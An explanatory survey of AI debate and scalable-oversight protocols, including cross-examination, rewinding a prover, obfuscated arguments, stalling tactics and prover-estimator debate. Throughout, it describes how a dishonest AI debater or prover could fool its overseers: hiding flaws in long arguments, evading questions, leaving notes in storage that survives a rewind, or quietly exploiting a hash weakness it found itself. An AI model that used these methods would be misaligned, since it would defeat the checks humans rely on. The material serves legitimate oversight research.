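The honest debater can refute the iceberg argument in the same way. He asks the copy whether "the iceberg's displacement" covers the ice and the air or only the ice. If the copy says only the ice, he points out that the overflow doesn't follow. If it says both, he points out that the air escapes and so doesn't sink lower in the water.

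### From PSPACE to NEXP

The guarantee that Irving and colleagues proved for ordinary debate covers only PSPACE. A machine with enough memory to hold one transcript could work out who wins under ideal play by going through all the possible debates one at a time. That machine could therefore compute, on its own, anything the judge can learn from such a debate.

Cross-examination removes this limit, because a saved copy has an answer to every question that Bob might ask it. These answers make up an exponentially long table that nothing later in the debate can change. Bob can have the judge look at any entry. The table is large enough to hold the exponentially long proof that a question in NEXP may need.

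In the dispute about the long computation, Barnes and colleagues use a copy of the opponent saved at the start of the debate. For every step and every bit of memory, the copy gives one answer more than half the time. The honest debater treats these answers as the opponent's written history of the entire computation. Since the claimed result is false, this history must contain a wrong step, and he narrows the debate down to it. A single step involves only a few bits, which the judge can read. If the opponent changes one of these bits, the honest debater asks the copy for the same bit several times and very probably gets an answer that contradicts her.

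For this to work, the honest debater has to know what the early copy would say about any of exponentially many bits. The proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and are copies of each other, so each knows everything the other knows. A reader of the writeup objected that two copies with different jobs might think about different things. One reply suggested having a single model play both sides and share its internal computations between them.

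### Imitating saved copies with people

Nobody can save a copy of a human debater, so the OpenAI team devised two substitutes.

- With backtracking, a debater who gets an unexpected answer about an earlier statement can take the debate back to that point. The opponent confirms what she meant, and they replay the debate from there. If a debate runs to the end without backtracking, both debaters could predict each other's answers, which has much the same effect as a commitment. This relies on good faith, because a debater who is losing could otherwise backtrack forever.
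- With teams of two, each debater has a partner who waits outside the room. In the version in *Debate update*, the partner comes in when a question arises, reads the debate only up to the disputed statement, and answers for the team. This rewards debaters for writing clear notes about what they mean.

In an earlier version of the team rule, the questioner's partner saw two answers, one from the opponent and one from the opponent's partner, and had to guess which was which. If he guessed correctly, his team won the debate. The researchers had not tested this version, and a reader soon found a flaw in it. A blind guess is right half the time, so any debater who thinks his chance of winning is below 50% should demand the guess at once.

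The evidence that cross-examination helps people is informal. Barnes and colleagues wrote that it seemed to help in practice and looked promising in several examples.

### When honest answers vary

Letting Bob pick the answers he quotes also puts an honest debater at a disadvantage. If an honest copy misunderstands a question one time in twenty, the chance of at least one bad answer in ten tries is about 40%, and a dishonest opponent needs only one to quote. The judge could ask to see all ten answers, and would then see that nine agree and one doesn't. This would protect the honest debater, but it would also excuse a dishonest one who rarely contradicts herself.

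Some questions have no clear answer. A reader pointed out that a dishonest questioner could ask something so obscure that an honest debater and her partner would probably answer it differently. Even when they agree, someone has to decide whether "dog" and "canine" count as the same answer.

A dishonest debater might refuse to commit herself by saying, for example, that the question is badly framed. Barnes and colleagues would let her opponent quote the refusal, so that she couldn't rely on the claim she had refused to confirm. But they thought some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat cross-examination. An honest debater may also refuse a question because it is badly framed, so the judge can't treat every refusal as a sign of dishonesty.

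Training might not settle on honest play either. Barnes and colleagues suspect that the game has no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies that both sides would want to keep. A dishonest debater wants her copies to agree with one another, but she doesn't want her opponent, another copy of the same model, to be able to predict them. They compare the game to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two identical players, where teammates lose if they make different moves and can't coordinate in secret. If one team always plays rock, the other learns to play paper. If a team's players choose at random, they make the same move only a third of the time. In training, two such teams could keep changing strategy forever.

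### Rewinding a single prover

Cross-examination needs an honest debater to ask the right questions. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) remove the second debater and let the verifier return the prover to an earlier state. They call this protocol a rewindable interactive proof.

The verifier saves the state of the AI model acting as the prover, asks it a question, restores the saved state, and asks another. Each restoration erases the previous question and answer from the prover's state, so none of its answers can depend on the other questions. The soundness guarantee covers only provers that the verifier can rewind in this way, but it holds however much computing power they have.

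The method builds on the interactive oracle proof, an older kind of protocol. The prover sends a very long message, perhaps billions of symbols, and the verifier reads only a few of them at random. This is safe because the prover must finish the message before it learns which symbols the verifier will read. But sending such a long message is impractical, so in most working systems the prover sends a hash of it instead.

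With rewinding, the prover works out the message but doesn't have to send it or its hash. The verifier saves the prover's state, asks for symbol 17, restores the state, and asks for symbol 4,002. A cheating prover may make up each symbol when asked, but its restored state has no record of the request for symbol 17 when it makes up symbol 4,002. Its answers to all possible requests therefore form a single message, fixed when the verifier saved the state. The prover could cheat equally well by sending that message in full, so rewinding doesn't improve its chance of success.

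A verifier could achieve something similar with two provers who cannot communicate. It would put all its questions to one, repeat a randomly chosen question to the other, and reject if the answers differ. This is much weaker, because the second prover checks only one answer. If the verifier asks 100 questions, a protocol that accepted false claims at most a third of the time may now accept them more than 99% of the time, and it takes many repetitions to bring the error back down. By contrast, Guan and colleagues prove that one rewound prover can replace any number of separated provers with no increase in error.

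### What the rewinding theorem guarantees

The main theorem of Guan and colleagues covers robust computations, whose results stay the same when a small fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. Chen and colleagues required robustness on every possible input, but Guan and colleagues require it only on the input in question. A batch of complaint letters with a clear winner therefore counts as robust, even if another batch would produce a close result. The verifier still needs some reason to believe that its batch is robust.

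The protocol has three stages.

1. The prover writes down every step of the computation, including each answer it claims to have received from the oracle, and puts this record into an error-correcting code. Two different records look different in many places once they are in the code, so a damaged version can be close to one valid record at most.
2. The verifier reads a few symbols by rewinding and checks that the record leads to the claimed result.
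3. The verifier picks oracle questions at random, recovers each question and its claimed answer from the record, and puts the same questions to the real oracle. It accepts only if every answer matches.

The code commits the prover to one record before the verifier chooses what to check, so it also stops the prover from relabelling an early letter to change which follow-up question comes 500th.

For a batch that is 1% robust, one run takes 180 oracle questions and accepts a false result with probability at most 1/3. Seven runs take 1,260 questions and reduce this bound to about 1 in 2,200. An honest prover always passes, and its work is proportional to the size of the computation, up to logarithmic factors. The verifier first reads the description of the computation and can reuse the information from that step for later inputs. After that, its running time depends only on the lengths of the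 input and output and on 1/ε.

### A test with handwritten digits

Guan and colleagues tested this on the handwritten digits from Irving and colleagues' debate experiment. Their oracle was a classifier that predicts a digit from six visible pixels and is right 59.4% of the time. The computation ran the classifier on many random sets of six pixels from the same image and determined whether most of the predictions were a particular digit, such as 5. The verifier had to check the answer with at most a 2^−40 chance of accepting a false one.

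The largest computation asked the oracle 2^26 questions, or about 67 million. These are median costs for some of the sizes tested, with running times as multiples of the time needed to do the computation directly:

| Oracle questions in the computation | Oracle questions the verifier asks | Verifier's time | Prover's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 76 | 6,976 | 4,809 |
| 65,536 | 76 | 46.2 | 117 |
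| 1,048,576 | 76 | 3.97 | 64.8 |
| 16,777,216 | 78 | 0.39 | 59.2 |
| 67,108,864 | 80 | 0.12 | 58.8 |

The verifier needs so few questions because the majorities were large. Typically, about 31% of the oracle's answers could be wrong without changing the result. If that share were 1%, the same certainty would take about 2,800 questions.

The running times make the protocol look worse than it would in real use, because the oracle's answers came from a table almost instantly, whereas a person or a large model would take much longer over each one. The task, however, favored the protocol, since Guan and colleagues used only images that gave clear majorities. They also note that a verifier could estimate a simple majority without a prover by sampling about as many views itself. The test therefore measures the protocol's overhead but doesn't show that rewinding helps with a task that needs it.

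A second test used Flock, a fast proof system for large batches of hash computations that commits to its long messages with a hash tree. Replacing the tree with rewinding made the prover 1.8 to 2.1 times faster, cutting its time on the largest batch from 19.8 seconds to 10.6. The prover no longer had to hash its messages, and it could leave parts of them unfinished until the verifier asked for them. It also needed a smaller safety margin because with a live verifier, unlike with Fiat–Shamir, a cheating prover gets only one attempt per run.

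### Memory that survives the rewind

The guarantee no longer holds if the prover can write to any storage that the verifier does not restore. A model with access to a shared file could write "symbol 17" there after the first question, read the note after the rewind, and use it to make its answers to both questions consistent. A web search log or a second model that stays running could carry the same information. The guarantee also fails for a cross-examined debater if its saved copies can leave messages for one another.

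The saved state must also include the prover's source of randomness. Language models usually choose their words partly by chance, so an honest model that draws new random numbers after each rewind might give two different versions of the same record. The verifier would then reject a true claim. Fixing the random numbers in advance prevents this, but that is harder to do with a human debater or a human judge acting as the oracle.

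Guan and colleagues suggest running the prover on trusted hardware or in a virtual machine that the verifier can save and restore. A company that trains its own model can do this, but a customer who reaches a model over the internet sees only its replies and has to trust the owner to restore it properly. Their estimates of the resources needed also leave out saving and restoring, although restoring a real model means copying its state, and the protocol restores the prover before every question.

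### If the prover can break the hash

Rewinding needs no cryptography, but BoLD, Quin, and the hash-tree protocol of Chen and colleagues all assume that a cheater can't find two inputs with the same hash. A cheater that could find them might commit to one history and later reveal another. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum also give a protocol that works without this assumption, but it covers a narrower class of computations.

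AI systems gave researchers new reasons to worry about such assumptions in 2026. Guan and colleagues point to two preprints from October, one by OpenAI and one by Anthropic's model Claude, with claimed refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT, a standard puzzle about satisfying logical conditions, takes exponential time in the worst case. Both preprints are still under review. If their results hold, a method by other researchers would also speed up attacks on elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects much internet traffic. The two companies announced in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (5 December 2026) that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They named no algorithms and said the weaknesses are not an immediate threat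 to the public.

None of this shows that hash commitments are broken. They don't rely on elliptic curves, and a faster general method for 3-SAT need not beat the best known attacks on a particular hash function. A commitment also has to hold only until the dispute ends, so an attack discovered afterward can't change the verdict. Because refereed delegation works with any collision-resistant hash, its users can replace one that looks weak.

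But they can do so only if they know about the weakness. In most uses of cryptography, verifiers can expect to hear about a new attack at about the same time as everyone else. When the prover is an advanced AI system, it may have found the attack itself, and the verifier would see nothing unusual in the hashes it sends.

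## Arguments whose flaw neither side can find

Hashing, cross-examination and rewinding all stop a debater from changing her argument after she sees the challenge. But she can still win with a false argument she never changes, if the honest debater can't say which step is wrong. Barnes and Christiano encountered this in 2020, after adding cross-examination to their physics debates, and called it the obfuscated arguments problem.

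In some debates, both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither can find the flaw in the argument for it. The argument is long, and a few wrong steps make it invalid, but neither debater knows which ones. The honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong. Questioning an earlier copy of his opponent doesn't help, because the copy gives consistent answers and doesn't know where the flaw is either.

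### A number that both sides know is not prime

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem using RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. Alice claims that the number is prime, and Bob knows that it isn't.

Bob can show that a number is not prime without finding a factor. By Fermat's little theorem, if n is a prime above 2, dividing 2^(n−1) by n leaves a remainder of 1. For n = 91 the remainder is 64, so 91 is not prime, but the calculation does not reveal its factors, 7 and 13. Computers can run tests like this quickly on numbers with hundreds of digits.

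Alice answers that every composite number has a prime factor no larger than its square root, so she only has to rule out factors up to that point. She picks a number X below the square root and claims that there is no factor up to X and none between X and the square root. One of the two claims must be false. But if Bob could always tell which one, he could keep halving the range and factor RSA-2048 in about 1,024 steps.

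So Bob has to guess. A 40-bit number (about 12 digits) has a square root of about 2^20, so 20 halvings narrow the range to a single candidate that the judge can test by division. If Bob guesses at each halving, he reaches the false claim in about one in a million debates. In the rest, the judge sees Alice make a true statement. A computer could try every candidate for a number this small, but RSA-2048 has about 2^1024 of them.

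Alice can also make the same complaint about Bob's proof that the primality test works, saying it contains a mistake she can't find. Whichever argument the judge examines, one debater says the next step is correct and the other says it is only probably correct. Every step the judge checks in Bob's proof is correct, but so is almost every step in Alice's. A judge who could check enough steps to notice the difference would not need a debate, because both sides could write out their full proofs for a checker to read.

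The example depends on factoring being hard, and AI has recently helped to factor larger numbers. In September 2026, Stephen Weis used Anthropic's model Claude to adapt existing software and factored the 896-bit number RSA-896 in ten days, with about 30 years of GPU time (Eisele 2026, *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*). On 1 December, the website *Is RSA broken?* still listed this as the public record and estimated that RSA-2048 would be about 35 billion times harder to factor by the same general method. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs 2026) reported in November that 2048-bit keys remained secure despite the agents' progress on 1024-bit keys. On 5 December, the day of the joint statement by Anthropic and OpenAI, *Has AI Broken RSA-2048 Encryption?* (Stone 2026) found no public evidence that anyone had broken RSA-2048.

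If AI debaters learned to factor RSA-2048, Bob would name the factor and win. Alice could then try to build the same kind of argument on another problem that neither can solve.

### Hiding a flaw in plain logic

Alice doesn't need a number with secret factors. Barnes and Christiano show how to defend any false claim F with statements that neither debater can check. Let A be one that both consider 50% likely, such as "the 10^30th decimal digit of pi is even". Alice makes two claims:

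- Claim 1: A is true.
- Claim 2: If A is true, then F is true.

Together they prove F. Since F is false, exactly one of them is false, and Bob doesn't know which. If he challenges claim 1, Alice picks another uncertain statement, B, and defends claim 1 with two more:

- Claim 1a: If B is true, then A is true.
- Claim 1b: If claim 1a is true, then A is true.

She can defend claim 2 in the same way with a third statement, C. Claim 2a is then "if C is true, claim 2 is true", and claim 2b is "if claim 2a is true, claim 2 is true". In logic, an if-then statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false, so just one of the four new claims is false:

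| Is A true? | Is the next statement true? | The only false claim |
|---|---|---|
| No | B is true | 1a |
| No | B is false | 1b |
| Yes | C is true | 2a |
| Yes | C is false | 2b |

Each further layer doubles the number of claims but leaves only one false, so after 20 layers Bob again has about a one-in-a-million chance of finding it. Alice knows no more than he does about where it is.

A judge would notice that pi has nothing to do with F, so in an ordinary debate Alice has to choose more carefully. In Barnes and Christiano's recipe, she looks for a relevant subclaim that is probably true if her answer is right and about 50% likely if it is wrong. The subclaim should also sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough to support her answer. After many rounds, either she is defending something true or she has collected false premises that she is allowed to assume,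 which make a false claim easy to defend.

The rules let Bob state precisely what he knows. He can give claim 1 a probability of 50%, and claim 2 a probability of zero given that claim 1 is true. These probabilities show the judge that the two claims can't both be true, but Bob still doesn't know which to attack. If he attacks claim 2, Alice may take claim 1 for granted, and claim 1 may be the false one.

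### How quickly random choices lose the errors

A few more errors don't help Bob much. Suppose an argument has 2^20 leaves (the small claims at the bottom that a judge can check), and 1,024 of them are false. Each time Bob picks a branch at random, he loses on average half of the false leaves he could still have reached. After ten rounds about one is left, and each later round halves his chance of ending on it.

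| False leaves out of 1,048,576 | Rounds until about one is left | Chance of ending on a false leaf |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 in 1,048,576 |
| 16 | 4 | 1 in 65,536 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 1 in 1,024 |
| 262,144 | 18 | 1 in 4 |

The number of rounds in the middle column is the base-2 logarithm of the number of errors. Barnes and colleagues conclude that if a debate has many more rounds than that, the honest debater probably won't find any error.

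In one example, two debaters, Alice and Bob, play a counting game in which they can count exactly only in short ranges and have to estimate in longer ones. Suppose both know the true total for a long range, and Alice claims 16 more. She estimates the count in each half, works out how far the two estimates fall short of her claim, and adds half of the shortfall to each. Each half is now about 8 too high, but Bob's estimates are too rough to show which one is further off. After four rounds the excess is down to about one, and after that most of the ranges have no excess. By the time they reach a range short enough to count, Alice's figure for it is probably correct.

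### Evidence from physics debates

Barnes and Christiano doubted that the RSA example would be a problem in a real debate. They were more worried by how easily people could make the same kind of argument about ordinary physics.

Beth Barnes encountered an early case while playing both sides of a debate about two pipes that squirt water. She was sure that without friction the water from both must travel equally far, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also use Bernoulli's principle, which says that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, to argue that one pipe squirts farther. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not find the flaw. She might still have won with the perpetual motion argument, but the judge would then have had to weigh one whole argument against another, which debate is supposed to make unnecessary.

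As far as the team could tell, it could construct such an argument for every physics question it was studying. It drew some of the arguments as trees, in which each answer depends on the answers to several subquestions. Three of these trees supported wrong answers about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. Nobody could tell at the early branches which half contained the mistake, and there seemed to be no easy way to find it without examining every node.

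The trees for correct answers looked much the same. Two had about 30 nodes each, with less than half of the argument written out. The debaters' largest disagreement at the leaves was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. A judge would often have had to be at least 99% sure about a point of physics to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to expect.

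Experts often reach an answer through intuitions and shortcuts that a lay judge can't check. To persuade the judge, an honest expert then has to build a longer argument that they never used themselves. Like a dishonest argument, it fails if any one of its many steps is wrong, so it may not stand out as the honest one.

All of this comes from a small internal study. The team aimed for 90% correct judgements, but it mostly tested its rules on its own members and contractors, looking for ways to break them. When it recruited judges online, it accepted people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly but got at least one easy physics problem wrong, so that the debate questions would still be hard for them. Barnes told Daniel Filan on his podcast in 2021 that the team had not "robustly experimentally shown" the effect. It had written a number of these arguments and judged them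 by inspection. A reader who asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws was told that nobody had tested this systematically. The trees are good evidence that their authors could not see an easy way to refute them, but a physicist new to them might do better.

### Which arguments a judge can trust

Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would expose its flaws. Such an argument is either small enough for the search to find a single flaw, or robust enough that its conclusion is right unless many steps are wrong. They believe many important decisions can't be justified by arguments of either kind.

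Such arguments make debate much less powerful than it had seemed. The PSPACE result of Irving and colleagues holds for ideal debaters. Barnes and Christiano argue that if the honest debater has only polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA, roughly those that a single short written proof can establish.

One reader suggested that each debater first write out a complete argument in language the judge understands, so that the opponent could quote any passage that lacks support. The reply was that this works only for arguments short enough to write down. A debater with polynomial time can write only a polynomial number of words, so the debate can't establish more than a single written proof could. The judge may be able to skip most of the argument, but the debaters must still get through all of it. The original hope was that debaters could guide a judge through an exponentially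 long argument by visiting only a few parts of it.

The argument for the MA bound was informal, but Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) have since proved a related limit in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. The limit depends on how easily false subclaims can overturn a conclusion, which they measure with fractional block sensitivity. If a conclusion needs all n subclaims to be true, its sensitivity is n, because any one false subclaim overturns it.

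A majority vote is much less sensitive. Suppose both sides accept a claim if most of 99 published papers support it, and Alice says 66 do. If the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 papers don't really support it, so checking one at random exposes her at least about 26% of the time. The sensitivity is about 4. But if she says only 50 papers support the claim, she loses the majority if even one of them doesn't, so Bob has to check all 50.

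In a nested argument, the sensitivities of the levels multiply. If each of d levels has a sensitivity of at least ρ, a checker needs to ask human judges on the order of ρ^d questions to tell reliably whether the conclusion is true. This holds even if the checker can see the whole tree and has help from an honest debater. For example, if an argument has 20 levels and every claim rests on two subclaims that must both be true, a checker needs about 839,000 questions to be right at least 90% of the time. A random search that favors the most influential subclaims comes close to this bound, so choosing questions more cleverly would help little.

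The theorem assumes that all the questions at the leaves are different and that the only way to learn a human's answer is to ask. It therefore doesn't rule out that Bob has some other insight into where Alice went wrong. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) describes a protocol that, for arguments with low sensitivity, lets an honest debater win with about as much computation as the opponent uses.

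### When failing to find a flaw counts as evidence

In the RSA debate, Alice may say that Bob's proof contains a mistake she can't find. Bob can reasonably reply that she should have found any mistake, because the proof is fairly short and finding a mistake in it would be far easier than factoring a 617-digit number.

Suppose the judge thinks an argument has a 50% chance of containing a flaw, and that a search would find an existing flaw 90% of the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance of a flaw drops to about 9%. But if the search would find an existing flaw only once in a million tries, finding nothing leaves the chance at almost exactly 50%.

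The judge has to know how hard the flaw is to find, and an honest debater may not be able to show this. The debater may not know, or may know only from having seen many similar problems. Even specialists misjudge the difficulty. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colors are enough for any map was accepted for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the mistake.

The 2024 post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers having Bob test whether Alice can answer the kind of question her argument depends on. He chooses two large primes, multiplies them, and asks a fresh copy of Alice about the factors of the result. Only Bob knows the answer, so if she claims there are none, he can prove her wrong.

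A reader objected that Alice could just say "I don't know". The reply conceded that this would count against her only if Bob's problem were about as hard as the disputed one, and that nobody knew how to state such a condition usefully. Alice might also notice that Bob's number looks different from the disputed one and admit ignorance only about Bob's.

For some problems, Bob can't make a test question whose answer he already knows. Suppose the task is to find an input that a cryptographic hash function turns into one fixed output. Bob would have to solve the problem himself before he could test Alice on it. If the output may vary, he can choose an input, hash it, and ask Alice to find an input that gives the same output. The post does not settle which real questions allow such tests.

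### Whether such arguments are recognizable or rare

A commenter on the same post suggested that Alice may be able to build an obfuscated argument only in special circumstances that a judge could learn to recognize. She has to spread her error thinly over many leaves. This is easy with prime factors but might be hard in most subjects, where a lie would soon contradict something else she has said.

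The reply was that weak forms of the problem are common. If someone asks for the best flight or the best design, Alice can offer the best she has found so far while knowing that more work would find a better one. But in most such cases, Bob can win if he gets more time to search. Factoring is different because it has no useful intermediate step between knowing no factor and knowing one. Showing that judges are safe would require proving that gaps this wide always come with some structure Bob can exploit.

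Another reader of Barnes and Christiano's post proposed that Bob open a second debate about whether Alice's argument is obfuscated. The reply was that Bob's reasons might be hard to defend, for example if he has solved many physics problems and Alice's approach feels messy to him. Barnes told Filan that in mechanics she might notice that an argument looked suspicious, because arguments about energy tend to be simpler. She said she would have no idea which approaches were reasonable in quantum physics.

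The same reader wondered whether the problem was peculiar to physics. Barnes expects it wherever a model has learned something from patterns in data. For example, a model might rely on a rule of thumb because it worked throughout training. To defend the rule in a debate, it could say how well the rule did on each half of the training data and invite its opponent to challenge either figure. But neither debater remembers how the rule did on each example, so the opponent can't tell which half to challenge. An honest debater with a good rule would be in much the same position as a dishonest one with a bad rule.

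Nobody in these exchanges had counted how often the problem arises. Barnes called her view pessimism and did not think she had established it in a way that should convince others.

### Running out the clock

A debater can also win with objections that her opponent knows how to answer, if the answers take too long. Kovařík and Carey analyzed this in a game where debaters reveal true facts and the judge stops listening after a fixed number of rounds.

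Suppose Bob needs ten rounds to show that a bridge is safe. Alice uses one turn to reveal that a certificate is missing, which looks fatal to his case. There is an innocent explanation, but Bob needs three more rounds to reveal the facts behind it. Five true objections like this add 15 rounds to his original ten, so he can't finish if the judge stops after 20.

Some questions favor one side even without such distractions. If the bridge is safe only when all 50 of its parts are sound, Bob has to go through all 50, while Alice only has to avoid mentioning them. In other cases the answer stays uncertain until the last fact is revealed. Kovařík and Carey's example asks whether the number of features with a certain property is odd or even, so each new one reverses the answer. A judge who thinks the property is rare will be confident after each round that there are no more, and will change the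 verdict each time another is revealed.

They suggest checking whether the result depends on who speaks first. If reversing the order changes the result a lot, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth. But an unchanged result proves little, because the question about 50 parts is unfair in either order. A judge could also hold a second debate on whether someone is arguing unfairly, but Kovařík and Carey warn that this may be harder to judge than the original question.

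Stalling was a problem for Barnes and Christiano too. When a randomly chosen debater got to pick the next claim to examine, a dishonest debater could return to the same question on each of her turns, and the debate might never reach anything the judge could settle. Barnes told Filan that the team worried about forced draws as much as losses, because a method that always ends in a draw is useless.

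One proposed solution was to deduct a small part of a debater's score each time they chose the next claim. An honest debater who knows where the flaw is regains the points when the judge sees it, while a debater who is only stalling keeps losing them. But a debater challenging an obfuscated argument can only guess where the flaw is, and loses points for each guess.

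## Making the claimant bear the cost of an unclear argument

In recursive debate, Alice presents an argument and Bob has to find any flaws in it, so a flaw that neither can find works in Alice's favor. Two protocols put the burden on Alice instead. One requires her to write out the whole argument in steps small enough for a person to check. In the other, Bob only has to estimate how likely each part is to be true, and Alice gains only if she can tell which of his estimates are wrong.

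### Writing out every step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a researcher who asks whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The researcher's instructions are to find the relevant studies, drop those with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomized trials that measure exam results after at least six weeks, and combine the remaining studies statistically. The debate then has three steps.

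1. Alice carries out the instructions and writes down everything she does. Where an instruction calls for judgement, she predicts what a human reader would say.
2. Bob reads her record and either accepts it or points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step, asking a human reader if necessary. If the step is wrong, Bob wins, and otherwise Alice does.

Obfuscation fails here because Alice never makes a claim about a large piece of argument that nobody has worked through. Bob can check every step in about the time Alice took to write it, so he finds any flaw. In the factoring example, Alice would have to write out more divisions than any computer could perform. The protocol is "doubly efficient" because the honest debater does little more work than it takes to solve the problem, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the judge does far less.

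Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculate how little the judge has to read. In a computation made of simple logic gates, Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob gives the number of one gate whose output he says is wrong. With about a million gates, Alice has to write down about a million outputs, but the judge reads only 23 bits, 20 for the gate's number and three for its output and two inputs. Doubling the size of the computation adds one bit to the judge's reading. No protocol can do much better when the answer depends on all n bits of the input, because the judge must then read at least log₂ n bits.

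### When readers disagree

People often give different answers to the same question, so the 2023 paper also has a version in which Alice predicts probabilities. Suppose she leaves out a study and predicts that 75% of readers would see a clear flaw in it. If Bob disputes her prediction, the judge asks many readers whether they see a clear flaw, and Alice wins if the share who see one is close enough to 75%.

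Tiny errors in such predictions could add up over a long computation, so the theorem depends on a number K that limits their combined effect. If no reader's probability changes by more than some amount, the probability of the final answer must change by at most K times that amount. The number of human answers the judge needs then grows with K², however long the computation is.

That number can still be very large. Even when K is 1, the judge in the published protocol must collect about 20 million answers to the disputed question to detect an error of 1/600 in Alice's prediction. The computer-checked version of the theorem uses different constants.

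The legal contract with 1,000 passages is a hard case here too. K is about 1,000, so K² is about a million, and having people read the contract would take less work. If readers never disagreed, the judge would need to ask about only one passage.

### What a full transcript costs

The protocol works only if somebody can write out the whole argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that for a large piece of software, the programmer would have to document how and why every part works, thoroughly enough to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

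An AI system may also reach its answer through a short argument that people can't follow. Suppose the argument has 1,000 steps, and justifying each one to a person takes 1,000 smaller steps. The full transcript then has a million steps. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers a shortcut in which Alice writes only the original 1,000 steps, Bob picks one, and she expands it, for a total of 2,000 steps. But Bob has to choose among 1,000 unexpanded steps, and if neither debater can tell which is false, the problem of obfuscated arguments returns.

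### Asking Alice where Bob is wrong

Prover-estimator debate keeps the shortcut but changes Bob's job. He no longer chooses which part to attack. As the estimator, he only gives probabilities, while Alice, the prover, splits up the claim and decides where the debate goes next. The July 2026 version of the protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues works like this:

1. Alice answers the main question yes or no, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes. A random draw with that probability produces a yes or a no, and Alice earns a small reward if it matches her answer.
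2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too low, too high or about right. She then splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A random draw from Bob's probabilities marks each subclaim true or false, which determines whether the claim above them holds. The protocol compares this result with Bob's earlier probability for that claim. If Alice said "too low", she earns the amount by which the result is higher, or pays the amount by which it is lower. If she said "too high", the payments are reversed.
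5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debate returns to step 2 with higher stakes.
6. When the claim is small enough, the human judge rules on it, and the ruling replaces the random draw.

Bob loses whatever Alice earns. He loses nothing for estimates that are far from the truth, as long as Alice can't tell whether they are too high or too low.

### Ten subclaims, one of them false

Suppose Alice's claim is true only if all ten of its subclaims are true. Both debaters know that exactly one subclaim is false, but neither knows which. Bob gives the main claim a probability of zero. He then says that exactly one subclaim is false and is equally likely to be any of the ten, so each has a 90% chance of being true.

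These figures are consistent. Bob gives probabilities for whole combinations because ten separate probabilities of 90% would imply a 35% chance that all ten subclaims are true, and Alice could point out that this contradicts his figure of zero.

Alice now picks a subclaim. It is probably true, in which case Bob's estimate of 90% is off by 0.1. She splits it into ten more, again so that at most one is false and nobody can tell which. Each of these has a 1% chance of being false (10% of 10%), so Bob says 99%. If the one he is estimating is true, he is off by only 0.01.

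The table shows what Alice would gain by saying "too low" if the judge ruled on her chosen subclaim at each level, before multiplying by the stakes.

| Level | Bob's estimate | If the subclaim is true | If it is false | Alice's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | gains 0.1 (90% chance) | loses 0.9 (10% chance) | 0 |
| Second | 99% | gains 0.01 (99% chance) | loses 0.99 (1% chance) | 0 |

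Saying "too high" also gains her nothing on average. In ordinary debate, Bob would have had to guess where the flaw was, and she would have won 99 debates out of 100.

Alice could do better if she secretly knew which subclaim was false. She would pick it, say "too high", and gain 0.9. A reader raised this possibility in the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), *Prover-Estimator Debate*, which summarizes the first version. Irving replied that the protocol assumes both debaters have the same knowledge and similar computing power, as two copies of one model would. A stronger Alice could make arguments that Bob can't defend against.

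### What the theorem promises

The theorem has two parts, where d is the number of times the debate splits a claim and ρ measures how sensitive the argument is.

- Completeness: if an honest Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is stable enough, she earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever Bob does.
- Soundness: for any strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob who holds her average reward to at most 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error η. He needs only moderately more computation than she does, as long as each split has few subclaims.

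With two splits and ρ = 4, an honest Alice earns an average reward of at least 1/64. If she answers only half of the questions correctly, she earns at most 1/128 plus η on average. Soundness holds even if her argument is unstable and nobody can evaluate its subclaims. Because both bounds apply to averages, the verdict on a particular question can still be wrong.

To prove soundness, Brown-Cohen and colleagues start with a Bob who gives every combination of subclaims the same probability. If a strategy like Alice's can distinguish his estimates from the truth, they adjust the estimates in the direction it reveals. After a limited number of adjustments, no such strategy can distinguish the two. Nobody can carry out this procedure, because each adjustment requires knowing the truth. The proof therefore shows that a good Bob exists, but he still has to be found through training.

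### Why the honest argument must be stable

An argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the probabilities of its subclaims cause an error of at most ρ·ε in its conclusion. This is the same quantity as the fractional block sensitivity that Li, Xun and colleagues use.

ρ is also 4 for a majority vote with two-thirds in favor. If 200 out of 300 studies find that a drug works, Bob can deny that most of them do by supposing that a random 50 of the 200 are wrong. Each of the 200 then has only a 25% chance of being wrong, but the conclusion is certain to fail because only 150 of the 300 studies still support the drug. An error of 0.25 in the probability of each finding becomes an error of 1 in the probability of the conclusion, so ρ = 4.

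An argument that needs all q of its subclaims has ρ = q, because Bob can overturn it with an error of only 1/q on each subclaim.

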